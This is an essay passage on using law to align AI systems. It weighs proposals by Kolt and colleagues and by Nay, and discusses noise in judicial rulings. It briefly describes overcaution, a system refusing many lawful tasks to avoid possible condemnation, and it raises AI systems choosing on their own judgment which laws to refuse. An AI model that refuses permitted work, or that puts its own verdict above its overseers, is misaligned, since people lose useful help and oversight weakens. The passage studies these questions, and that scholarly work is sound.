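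A system that avoids everything a few judges might condemn will refuse to do many lawful and useful things. Kolt and colleagues also warn against overly rigid obedience, since breaking a law is sometimes excusable or even right, as in an emergency or some acts of civil disobedience.

Some decisions have no cautious option. An asylum judge who wrongly denies a claim may send someone back to persecution, and one who wrongly grants a claim gives protection that the law did not allow. A criminal sentence can be too short as well as too long. Researchers have found the largest differences between judges in these decisions, which also require an AI system to know the best answer, not just the permitted ones. Noise in legal rulings is therefore a much stronger objection to treating law as a full account of what is good than to treating it as a limit on conduct.

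Neither proposal fully defends the more ambitious use. Kolt and colleagues reject it outright, because law does not address many moral questions and covers only a small part of what a community values. Nay comes closer by making law the core of alignment and giving ethics a supporting role. But he acknowledges that public law mostly sets out what people must not do, and that it may not show which goals an AI system should pursue for society's benefit. Perfectly consistent judges would not fill that gap, because learning every ruling on negligence would not teach a system how to comfort someone whose child has died.

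Even when law is used only to set limits on an AI system, developers need some other standard for judging which laws are too unjust to follow. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would clearly refuse to obey laws that support genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. If developers let a system decide for itself which laws to refuse, they give it the kind of discretion that produces disparity between judges, and two systems with different training could refuse different laws. If they don't, the system will enforce whatever the legislature enacts. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could use international human rights as a check on national law. But rights such as equality and fair treatment are also broad standards, and one of the two principles that most divided the models in the study by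 He and colleagues concerned equality and fair treatment.
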